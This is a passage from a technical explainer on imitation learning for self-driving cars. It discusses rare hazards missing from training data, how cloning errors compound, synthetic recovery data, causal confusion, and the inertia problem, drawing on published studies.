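The factor of a million is illustrative and depends on two conditions that are hard to meet together in behaviour cloning. Gradients from ordinary driving cancel out only once the network has learned to drive normally. But the inequality also assumes that a gradient's size does not depend on whether the example is critical, and Liu and Feng justify this mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's values are still random. Their general point does not depend on the exact factor.

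Developers may not notice the problem, because the training loss is an average over all examples. Suppose that a policy's steering-wheel angle is off by 1 degree in ordinary driving and by 10 degrees in the one example in a million that shows a hazard. With squared errors, the losses are 1 and 100, and the hazard contributes 0.0001 to an average of about 1. If further training reduced the ordinary loss by 1%, the error in the hazard could grow from 10 degrees to 100 and the average loss would still fall.

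Liu and Feng's most direct remedy is to train only on the critical data, but they acknowledge that such data are hard to identify. Crashes alone are not enough, because a policy also needs near misses, in which someone avoided a crash. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving until another road user does something dangerous.

### Trouble that careful drivers avoid

Good drivers have few near misses. They slow down before a blind bend and hang back from a swaying trailer, so their recordings seldom show what happens to a driver who doesn't, or how to recover. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, call this the human filter pitfall. Data from human-driven vehicles have gaps where people know how to avoid dangerous situations, and an automated vehicle may still get into those situations.

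Koopman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency-braking system that works poorly when an obstacle lies in a tight curve. If drivers habitually slow down for such curves, years of records may show no problem. An automated vehicle that takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow will then depend on the braking system where it is weak. Koopman and colleagues were writing about using past records to argue that a system is safe, but the same reasoning applies to training data.

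A Good-Turing estimate calculated from human recordings gives only the chance that a human driver's next situation will be new. A policy that drives differently meets different situations, and its small errors can carry it into positions that no demonstrator occupied (see the next section). A developer could therefore get a low estimate from the recordings and still put a car on the road that is often in unfamiliar situations.

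Some developers deliberately filter the data a second time. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla chose recordings from its customers' cars to train the network that plans the car's path. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The engineer Dhaval Shroff said, "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." This keeps out a good deal of bad driving, and videos of drivers handling hazards skilfully should still pass. But a labeller looking for five-star driving has good reason to reject a video of a driver who drifts towards the kerb and then corrects, because it shows a mistake as well as a recovery.

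Recordings of supervised automated driving also leave situations out, because the supervisor intervenes. When a Wayve car stopped behind a parked car in Whitehall, the safety driver steered round it, so the recording cannot show how the software would have got out on its own. Waymo argues more generally, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over", and that there is no substitute for such miles. Waymo offers no examples or counts, and the claim favours it over rivals whose cars still have supervisors.

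There is some independent reason to believe it, though. Waymo's researchers search their driving logs for rare scenes, including ones where pedestrians behave unsafely because the vehicle is automated. Someone might step in front of a robotaxi to see whether it stops, for example. A conventional car driven by a person would never record that, however many miles it drove.

The human filter has one large exception, because a car also records the traffic around it, including drivers who are tired, reckless or lost. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) of Waymo tested whether a network could learn from these other road users. They trained models to predict how the traffic around the recording car would move, but left that car's own path out of the training. The models then predicted that path reasonably well. Training on 10 miles of observed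 driving helped as much as training on 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so recordings from a different vehicle might be less useful. The comparison also used average error, so it does not show how much the models learned from the few drivers who got into trouble.

### The case for generalisation

The 100,000-hazard example assumes that each kind of hazard must be learned separately. A defender of learning would reply that a driver who has braked for a mattress doesn't need to have seen a sofa in the road to brake for one. If the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and one recording of any member is enough for the whole family, then each family occurs once in 100 million miles and appears about ten times in a billion recorded miles. The vehicle then meets a hazard from an unrecorded family only once in 2.2 billion miles, compared with once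 in 110,000 miles when each kind had to be recorded separately.

The reply holds only if hazards that look alike call for the same response. Koopman gives a counterexample in which a person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent data set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a policy that has learned to handle only fixed stop signs will drive off too soon.

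Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds are exceptions of this sort. A billion recorded miles would still lack 90.5% of them, and the vehicle would meet an unrecorded one about every 11 million miles. Liu and Feng give the human rate as roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. If one in ten of the vehicle's encounters with unrecorded exceptions killed someone, those encounters alone would make it nearly as deadly as a human driver. Good generalisation over the other 99% of kinds would therefore not be enough to show that the vehicle was safe.

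Baniodeh and colleagues report the largest published study of how driving policies' performance improves with scale. Their data came from Waymo's safety drivers and contained no automated driving. They list 447,000 hours (rounded to about 500,000 in their summary) and 5.6 million miles, which they cut into 541 million training examples, each with 5 seconds of history and 11 seconds of future movement to predict. The models received road geometry, traffic lights and the past positions of nearby road users, but no camera images, and predicted the paths of eight road users together.

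The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable values, at seven levels of computing effort. For the best model at each level, the loss followed

    L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

C is the total computation used in training, not coverage, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant L∞ is a minimum that more computation does not lower. With ten times the computation, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

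Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor more likely reflects the limited size of the data set, the overlap between examples and the simple inputs than the real unpredictability of traffic, which no amount of data would remove. They also found that the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computation. They suggest that driving may need relatively more data because less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates the data and unusual manoeuvres are so scarce.

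Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. The models failed less often as computation increased, in a pattern similar to the fall in loss. This is better evidence than a prediction score, and it bears on the dispute about open-loop testing. Earlier studies found that good open-loop scores did not carry over to closed-loop driving, but they compared models of different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale and found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together. They caution that the range of computation they tested is too narrow to establish a mathematical law for the driving results.

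The study counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The published trend combines all three kinds of failure, so the total can fall because the cars keep pace with traffic better, even if collisions stay the same. The study shows that larger models trained on more data drive more like Waymo's safety drivers in varied traffic. It does not measure how they cope with hazards absent from the data, and the fitted curve does not separate those hazards from ordinary driving.

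Other groups have reported mixed results. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 30,000 hours of driving in which performance followed a power law in the amount of data and adding more long-tail scenes brought large gains. In another study, from 2025, the largest models overfitted, meaning they matched their training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

Tesla's best-known figure is less formal and comes from Isaacson, who reports that the company's planning network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips, and became really good after one and a half million. Some accounts give the threshold in frames, but Isaacson gives it in clips and uses frames only for the 10 million that the project had analysed by early 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since 10 million frames across one and a half million clips is fewer than seven frames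 per clip. Isaacson does not report what "work well" meant or how many clips showed anything unusual. A threshold of this kind is plausible for ordinary competence. But in the 100,000-hazard example, the car would drive well in everyday traffic long before it had a billion miles of data, and even at a billion miles all but about 15 kinds of hazard would still be missing or nearly missing from the data.

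### Choosing the rare scenes

If more recordings of everyday driving mainly improve average performance, developers have reason to select recordings instead of just collecting more. In their survey, Xu, Cui and colleagues argue that large amounts of low-value data bring rapidly diminishing returns. They propose scoring each scene by how dangerous it is, how uncertain the current policy is about it and how much it differs from the existing training data. A scene's value would fall once the policy had learned to handle it.

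Waymo's public data set for end-to-end driving is an example of such a selection. Xu, Lin and colleagues (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) began with driving logs in which software had already labelled the positions, movements and predicted paths of everything nearby. They wrote search rules for categories such as construction, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. Examples include a cyclist losing control, an open car door on a narrow road and a fire at the roadside. They also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects.

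In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30% of them, which leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The finished set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, taken from both manual and automated driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues give its length as about 12 hours, although that many segments would last about 22 hours.

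A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,100. A taxi that covers 200 miles a day would drive such a mile roughly every two weeks. These scenes are therefore rare by the standards of ordinary data sets but far more common than the hazards in the worked example, which together turned up once in 100,000 miles. The 0.03% also covers all the categories combined, so any particular event is much rarer. The search relies largely on software labels, so an object that the software failed to recognise would often match none of the rules.

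The data set gives some direct evidence that a lower average error does not reliably mean better driving in rare scenes. Waymo invited outside teams to submit policies and evaluated each one by the average distance between its path and the recorded one, and by a score based on human ratings of alternative paths. Across 19 submissions, the two measures were only loosely related. WayNet had one of the smallest average errors but a much lower rating score than most others, while HMVLM had a larger error than many and scored near the top. Training on the rare scenes raised the score of Waymo's own simple baseline only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10 on a separate set of similar scenes.

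## How small errors grow when the copied driver is in control

When a policy is driving, its mistakes change what its cameras see next. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second down the middle of a motorway lane, and the policy lets it point one degree too far to the right. The car drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres per second. If its side starts 85 centimetres from the lane marking, it will reach the marking in about two and a half seconds. A human driver would have corrected the drift much earlier, so the training data contain few images from that far off centre. The policy is therefore more likely to steer wrongly there than in the middle of the lane, and if it does, the next view will be even less like the training data.

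Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those a policy encounters in use. Taking a car to a new city can cause it, but here the policy's own errors do, even on roads that the recordings cover well.

Dean Pomerleau faced this problem with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), an early neural network for steering cars that he built in 1989 and that was very small by later standards. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at Nvidia, 2016) credits ALVINN with showing that a network trained end to end could steer a car on public roads. Its training data paired images of the road with a human driver's steering commands (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). Pomerleau saw that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows a network how to get back there. So he used software to shift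 and rotate the recorded images, making the car appear out of position, and paired each altered image with steering that would correct it.

### From one mistake to many

A short calculation shows how much damage such mistakes can do. Call the driver whom the policy copies the expert. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and e the average probability, per decision, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert met. Each step of bad driving costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

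    extra cost ≤ e × T²

The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kinds of situation the recordings contain.
2. The chance that it makes a first mistake at some point in the drive is therefore at most e added up over T decisions, or eT.
3. After that mistake the car may be anywhere. The bound assumes the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1, and at most T steps remain.
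4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives eT × T.

If e = 0.0001 and T = 600, which is one minute at ten decisions a second, at most 6% of drives contain a mistake, and the bound is 36 steps of bad driving per drive, averaged over all drives. The average would reach 36 only if every mistake fell on the first decision and spoiled the whole minute. If mistakes are equally likely throughout, a drive that goes wrong does so about halfway through on average, and a policy that never recovers averages about 18 steps of bad driving per drive.

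The result is very different if mistakes can be put right. Let u be the most that one mistake could add to the cost of a drive if the expert took over immediately afterwards. An expert who can always bring the car back within ten steps makes u at most about 10. Now imagine that the policy drives the first part of the trip and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two would choose differently at that step. This happens with probability e and adds at most u. It takes T such moves to get from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the policy, so

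    extra cost ≤ u × e × T

which is 0.6 in the example.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Worst case, eT² | Policy never recovers | Recovery within ten steps, ueT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 36 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 144 | 69 | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,490 | 6 |

A drive ten times as long has ten times as many errors if the driver can recover from its mistakes, and more than eighty times as many if it can't. Beyond about 17 minutes, the worst-case number of errors exceeds the number of decisions in the drive, so the figure is no longer meaningful.

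However, e means different things in the two formulas. In the formula with u, it is the error rate in the situations the policy's own driving leads to. A policy might choose wrongly once in 10,000 decisions in the middle of the lane and once in five near the marking. A developer who has only recordings of good driving would measure only the one in 10,000, so they could not claim the 0.6.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

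Ross and colleagues proposed a way to lower the error rate where it matters. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
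5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because a poor policy would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A simple controller updated the steering five times a second using a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. With plain behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

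A second game, Super Mario Bros., shows the same effect as the human filter from the previous section, although the expert was a planning algorithm. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the training data never showed how to get over one from close up. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there. Under DAgger, the player also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then supplied the correct actions for those positions, and the player learned to get free.

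DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of about ueT plus a constant. Here e is the error of the best available policy on all the data collected over the rounds. The guarantee is therefore weak for a network that cannot fit the expert's behaviour in all those situations, however many rounds the developer runs.

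The method is harder to use with a real car. To get a label for a car drifting towards a parked van, someone has to let it drift. The human must then show the right steering without controlling the car, or work it out afterwards from the recording. Both are unnatural, because people steer by turning the wheel and watching how the car responds. An hour's driving at ten decisions a second needs 36,000 labels, and each new version of the policy needs more because it gets into different situations. If a safety driver takes over instead, the car is safe and the data gain a real recovery, but they don't show what the policy would have met next. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible in many applications, and that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant approach.

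### Synthetic recoveries

Nvidia returned to Pomerleau's remedy with much more data and computing power. An intermediate project, DAVE, had trained a small radio-controlled car to drive off-road, but it covered only about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Bojarski and colleagues then collected about 72 hours of ordinary driving on public roads for the system now known as PilotNet. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and added extra frames of curves to offset the large share of straight road. They wrote that human driving alone was not enough, because a network that has not learned to recover from mistakes will let the car drift slowly off the road.

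Bojarski and colleagues' test car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the central one would have seen if the car had been further to that side. To simulate other positions and all rotations, software warped the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, but they did not find the distortion a serious problem for training. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. The shifts and rotations varied at random, with twice the spread they measured in human drivers.

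Bojarski and colleagues used the same warping to test the network in closed loop. A simulator played a recorded video, altered each frame to match where the network had steered, and passed it back to the network. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and returned the car to the centre. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns into other roads, the network steered about 98% of the time. If each intervention took six seconds, as they assumed for their simulator, that is one intervention every five minutes. The network also steered for 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without an intervention. These results are encouraging for lane following with little data, but PilotNet controlled only the steering and did not have to decide whether to pass anything.

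In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Other software had already turned the scene into a drawing from above, with lanes, traffic lights, the planned route and a box for every road user, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, pure imitation was not enough. When a vehicle was parked at the side of a narrow street, the policy would get stuck behind it or hit it, although there was a way past.

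Bansal and colleagues altered the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path fixed, moved a point near its middle by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points, so that its second half showed the car returning to its original course. They discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept some that left the road or ran into another vehicle, because the real recordings contained no such events. Each altered example counted one-tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

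A path that hits something is a bad example to imitate, so the training also needed a way to penalise it. One of the added terms was a collision loss:

    L = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y)

The sum runs over all the points of a drawing W pixels wide and H pixels high. B is the predicted likelihood that the car will occupy a point, and O is 1 if another road user occupies it and 0 if not. The loss is zero when the car's predicted position overlaps no other road user, and it grows with the overlap. Behaviour cloning scores a path only by its distance from the driver's path. With this extra term, a path that clips the parked van scores worse than one equally far from the driver's path on the safe side.

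Bansal and colleagues also ran ablation experiments, which remove parts of a training method to see how much each contributes, and report that each change was important. The finished policy handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights in a real car. They thought highly interactive manoeuvres such as merging might still need reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error.

Synthetic recoveries have limits. The other road users in an altered example still move as they did in the recording, although a real cyclist might react to a car half a metre closer. The fitted curve is only a guess at a good recovery, since nobody drove it. Developers also have to choose which mistakes to add. A policy can learn to return to its lane from half-metre shifts, but they include no examples of getting out of a junction it should not have entered.

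### When longer drives carry no extra penalty

For more than a decade, researchers commonly took the T² bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that in some conditions cloning does much better than the bound suggests. If p is the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a drive, the extra cost is at most pT. In the older argument, p can be up to eT, which gives the eT² bound again.

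Their analysis treats each drive as a single item of data. The policy and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them is driving. The training data, which come from the expert's drives, therefore give direct information about p. If the developer trains with the logarithmic loss, p shrinks as the number of recorded drives grows, and does not rise with the length of the drive. For this loss, the policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the loss for one example is

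    ℓ = ln( 1 / probability the policy gave to the expert's action )

With n recorded drives and N possible policies to choose from, the guarantee is

    extra cost ≤ 8T × ln(2N/δ) / n

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose N is a million and δ is 1%. With 15,300 recorded drives of one minute each, the extra cost is at most about 6 steps. For ten-minute drives it is at most about 60, so it grows in proportion to T instead of T². A real network has vastly more than a million possible settings, and the numbers here serve only to show the growth. The recorded drives must also be as long as the drives the guarantee covers, so the ten-minute case needs ten times as many hours of recording.

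The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that some setting of the network's adjustable values reproduces the expert exactly. It also assumes that the network uses the same values at every step of the drive, as practically all networks do.

Human drivers meet the other two assumptions less well. A driver may hear a siren or remember that a school is about to close for the day, and a network that receives only camera images cannot reproduce decisions based on either. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best available policy makes some errors, the resulting loss in performance can still grow with T². Drivers also differ; one may wait behind the parked van while another pulls out. When the expert's choices vary like this, the number of drives needed can again grow with the square of their length, unless no single choice affects the outcome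 much.

Foster and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern. They trained policies to imitate experts in several simulated tasks, including making a figure walk, playing an Atari game and racing a car. The experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same design as its expert, so an exact copy was possible. Longer episodes made little difference in the first two tasks and a mild difference in the racing game. In a fourth task, closing brackets in the right order, error did grow with length, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

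The theory also implies that, under these assumptions, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general. This does not contradict the kart experiment, because the kart's controller was a linear formula applied to pixel colours and almost certainly could not reproduce a human player exactly. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice for reasons of this kind. In one of their constructed examples, copying the expert's first move is very hard but correcting a wrong first move is easy, so a policy that can practise corrections learns far faster.

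### Steering angles and exponential growth

Both guarantees count whether the policy's action matches the expert's. This makes sense for pressing a button, but steering is continuous. If the driver turned the wheel 10 degrees and the policy turned it 9.99, that would count as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy can be arbitrarily close to a continuous expert on average and still almost never match it. In the older bound, e would then be 1, making the bound useless. Few driving policies use the logarithmic loss, either. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) give squared error as the typical choice for continuous actions in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

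An engineer might reply that an error of a hundredth of a degree doesn't matter. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it can. They consider systems that are stable in a strong sense, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Even among these, they construct problems in which every method of learning from recordings alone can end up with an error of at least

    constant × min( 1.05^T × ε,  1/(M·L²) )

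Here ε is the scale of a good method's error in the expert's own situations. The first term doubles about every 14 steps and grows about 130-fold over 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The second term is an upper limit. L and M limit how quickly and how sharply the policy's output can change with the situation.

The proof uses two systems that react differently to control, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell which system it is controlling, because the recordings do not contain enough information about how the system responds away from the expert's path. Each expert keeps its own system steady, but the same corrections would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe because both systems settle by themselves, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore risks applying the wrong corrections, however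 cleverly the learner uses the recordings.

The theorem covers only simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues tested some alternatives on one of their difficult systems. Plain cloning with squared error did badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. It did better still when it predicted "chunks" of four or eight actions and carried out each chunk before observing the system again. The test was deliberately awkward, though. The system was stable without control, so sending no control signal at all beat every learned policy in the long run. Chunks also delay a car's reactions in traffic. At ten decisions a second and 20 metres per second, a car that commits to eight actions travels 16 metres before it can react.

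Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning can work without errors growing exponentially, provided the expert corrects disturbances and the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. This is the best theoretical support for recovery data. However, the theorem assumes that the expert really visited those positions, while PilotNet's warped images and ChauffeurNet's fitted curves only imitate such visits.

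| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of extra cost with length of drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning | The error rate is known only in the expert's situations | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues on DAgger | An expert labels the policy's own situations, and mistakes are recoverable | T |
| Foster and colleagues on cloning | An exact copy is possible, the expert is consistent, and all steps share the same adjustable values | T |
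| Simchowitz and colleagues on simple policies | Actions are continuous, the system's response is unknown, and the recordings are narrow | Exponential up to a ceiling, in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues on spread data | Actions are continuous, the expert corrects disturbances, and the recordings are spread widely | Limited |

The results are compatible because Foster and colleagues assume that the policy can match the expert exactly, while Simchowitz and colleagues study what happens when it can only come close. The exponential result also shows only that errors can grow this fast in some continuous tasks. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous controls, and it did no worse on longer walks.

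Real cars fall somewhere in between. A car pointed slightly off course with its wheels straight does not return to its lane by itself, so it lacks the stability that the exponential theorem assumes, but its drift grows steadily rather than exponentially. Engineers also know a lot about how a car responds to steering. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that someone who knows how a system responds can avoid the problem by allowing only policies that keep it stable. Many driving policies already output waypoints and leave the steering to a separate controller, which probably removes much of the danger from the car's own mechanics. This helps much less with traffic, because nobody has a comparably good model of what a cyclist will do when the car comes too close.

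### High scores from a policy that cannot drive

An open-loop test cannot detect this growth, because it measures the error rate only in situations the expert encountered. Researchers have found that a model given little more than the car's recent motion can score well on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city driving.

This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and the model predicts that it will simply carry on. If the driver is in fact accelerating gently, at 0.3 metres per second squared, the prediction is wrong by 15 centimetres after one second and by 1.35 metres after three. Most recorded driving is about that uneventful. When the driver brakes for a parked van, the falling speed appears in the model's input, and the model predicts more braking. Put in control of the car, the same model would have no driver to do the initial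 braking and would hit the van. (The next section deals with policies that learn shortcuts of this kind.)

Given the results of Waymo's scaling study, a developer can still reasonably use open-loop scores to compare versions of one design, but those scores are much weaker evidence that any version can drive.

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The recording procedure targeted left turns, right turns and straight crossings at each junction, but 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving. Between the tenth and the fiftieth pass through the data, the average error on held-out examples roughly halved. A combined score for how well the network detected turns, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, so most of the improvement in average error had little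 to do with turning. Because the held-out examples came from the same recordings as the training examples, Kieto did not treat either measure as evidence of driving ability.

In closed loop, the version from the tenth pass drove for hours without a collision or human help, including on routes outside its training data. At 20 decisions a second, an hour is 72,000 decisions. The worst-case bound gives no guarantee over that many decisions, so either the policy's mistakes were small or it corrected them.

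The simulation made correction fairly easy. Each training run began with the car up to 25 centimetres to one side and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so the data included a few recoveries. The policy also received 25 points along the centre of the lane ahead, calculated from the simulator's exact map and the car's exact position, so it always had accurate information about how far it had strayed. A real car has to estimate both the map and its position. The simulation also had no other traffic. Kieto reports observations of these drives, not measurements. The car recovered from large deviations, but Kieto does not claim that it would do so reliably.

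## Copying the wrong cause and the wrong habit

A policy can also go wrong in situations its recordings show thousands of times. It may have learned to act on the wrong signal, or to steer halfway between two good paths. The driver may have known something the vehicle's sensors don't pick up. Or the policy may have accurately copied bad driving. More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily fix these faults.

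### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same drives. A camera inside the car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. For one network, an engineer masks the dashboard. Both networks learn to predict the driver's braking well, but only the one with the masked dashboard can drive. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

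Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds and the network makes ten decisions a second. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two errors each time, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops. That is 120 errors in an hour of 36,000 decisions, or 99.7% accuracy. The same policy never brakes when it controls a car. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too, and a thousand more hours of recordings would leave the accuracy at 99.7%.

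Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a signal that accompanies the driver's action in the data but does not cause it. It arises easily in driving because, as the nuScenes scores in the previous section suggest, a car's recent motion predicts the driver's next action well. On the road, however, that motion results from the policy's own previous actions, so the policy ends up repeating them. Adding inputs can make a policy worse because each one may contain information about the previous action.

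De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some networks the previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a digit in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the digit had lower prediction error but a worse game score.

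They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted better drove worse on every measure, though the collision counts varied widely around their averages. Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion, but causal confusion would produce this pattern.

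### The car that would not start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a common form of this fault, which they call the inertia problem. If a car records ten examples a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300. In all but the last, the speed is zero and the driver stays off the accelerator. The policy can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, whatever the light shows.

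Codevilla and colleagues recorded 100 hours of driving in one town of the CARLA simulator. The demonstrator was a program that had the exact position of everything around it. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". They trained versions of the network on different amounts of data and tested them on 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, in the same town and in a new one. The table gives the share of drives that ran out of time, mostly because the car stopped and stayed still.

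| Test conditions | Timeouts, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, no traffic | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather, no traffic | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather, no traffic | 4% | 42% |
| New town, new weather, regular traffic | 6% | 28% |

When the training data grew from 10 hours to 100, the share of successful drives in the empty new town in new weather fell from 91% to 55%. The car ran fewer red lights in the training conditions (27% instead of 47%) but more in the new town and weather (78% instead of 64%). All 100 hours were recorded on the same streets, so the extra data added many more examples of waiting but little variety.

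More data did not always hurt, as the second row of the table shows. Chance also affected the results. Of two networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, one ran into other vehicles more often and the other kept stopping for no reason.

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input, which the network needs to control acceleration and braking, but also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This second task encourages the network to use visual cues such as free road and traffic lights. In a new town and new weather without traffic, adding this task raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic, the rate rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

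### Finding and removing false causes

Another remedy is to hide the suspect input some of the time. Waymo's ChauffeurNet randomly dropped the car's past motion during training, as *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) recounts. But other inputs often carry the same information. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone study, withholding the last speed command led the policy to use the measured speed as a shortcut instead. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses adversarial training to counter the same self-copying. The method worked well on six control tasks with simple numerical inputs but gave no significant gain with images.

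As their own remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs visible, then run it with different subsets to see which performs best. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates a score for each input instead of trying every subset. It found the true causes in both control tasks after tens of trial runs. But it needs those runs and an image broken down into separate factors, and they did not test it on realistic driving.

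Recording drivers' gaze is an easier way to identify which parts of the image matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and added a term to the training loss that penalises the network when its internal activity concentrates on other parts of the image. The gain over plain cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's. The car needs no eye tracker after training. The method assumes that drivers look at what matters, though the researchers acknowledge that even experts get distracted.

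*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a finished planner has this fault by removing one detected object at a time from its input and measuring how far the planned path moves. It compares this movement with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on the object's type, its time to collision and whether it is in the car's way. In SparseDrive, a published planner, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, but in some scenes an irrelevant object moved the path as far as a hazard did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 10 centimetres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. The audit covers only objects and map features, so it would miss a planner that relies too much on the car's own speed.

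In November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still described shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

### Steering between two good paths

Suppose an obstacle lies in the road, and half the recorded drivers passed it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. Let x be the sideways position the policy chooses, with the obstacle at 0 and left negative. The average squared error is

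    ½(x + 1.5)² + ½(x − 1.5)²  =  x² + 2.25

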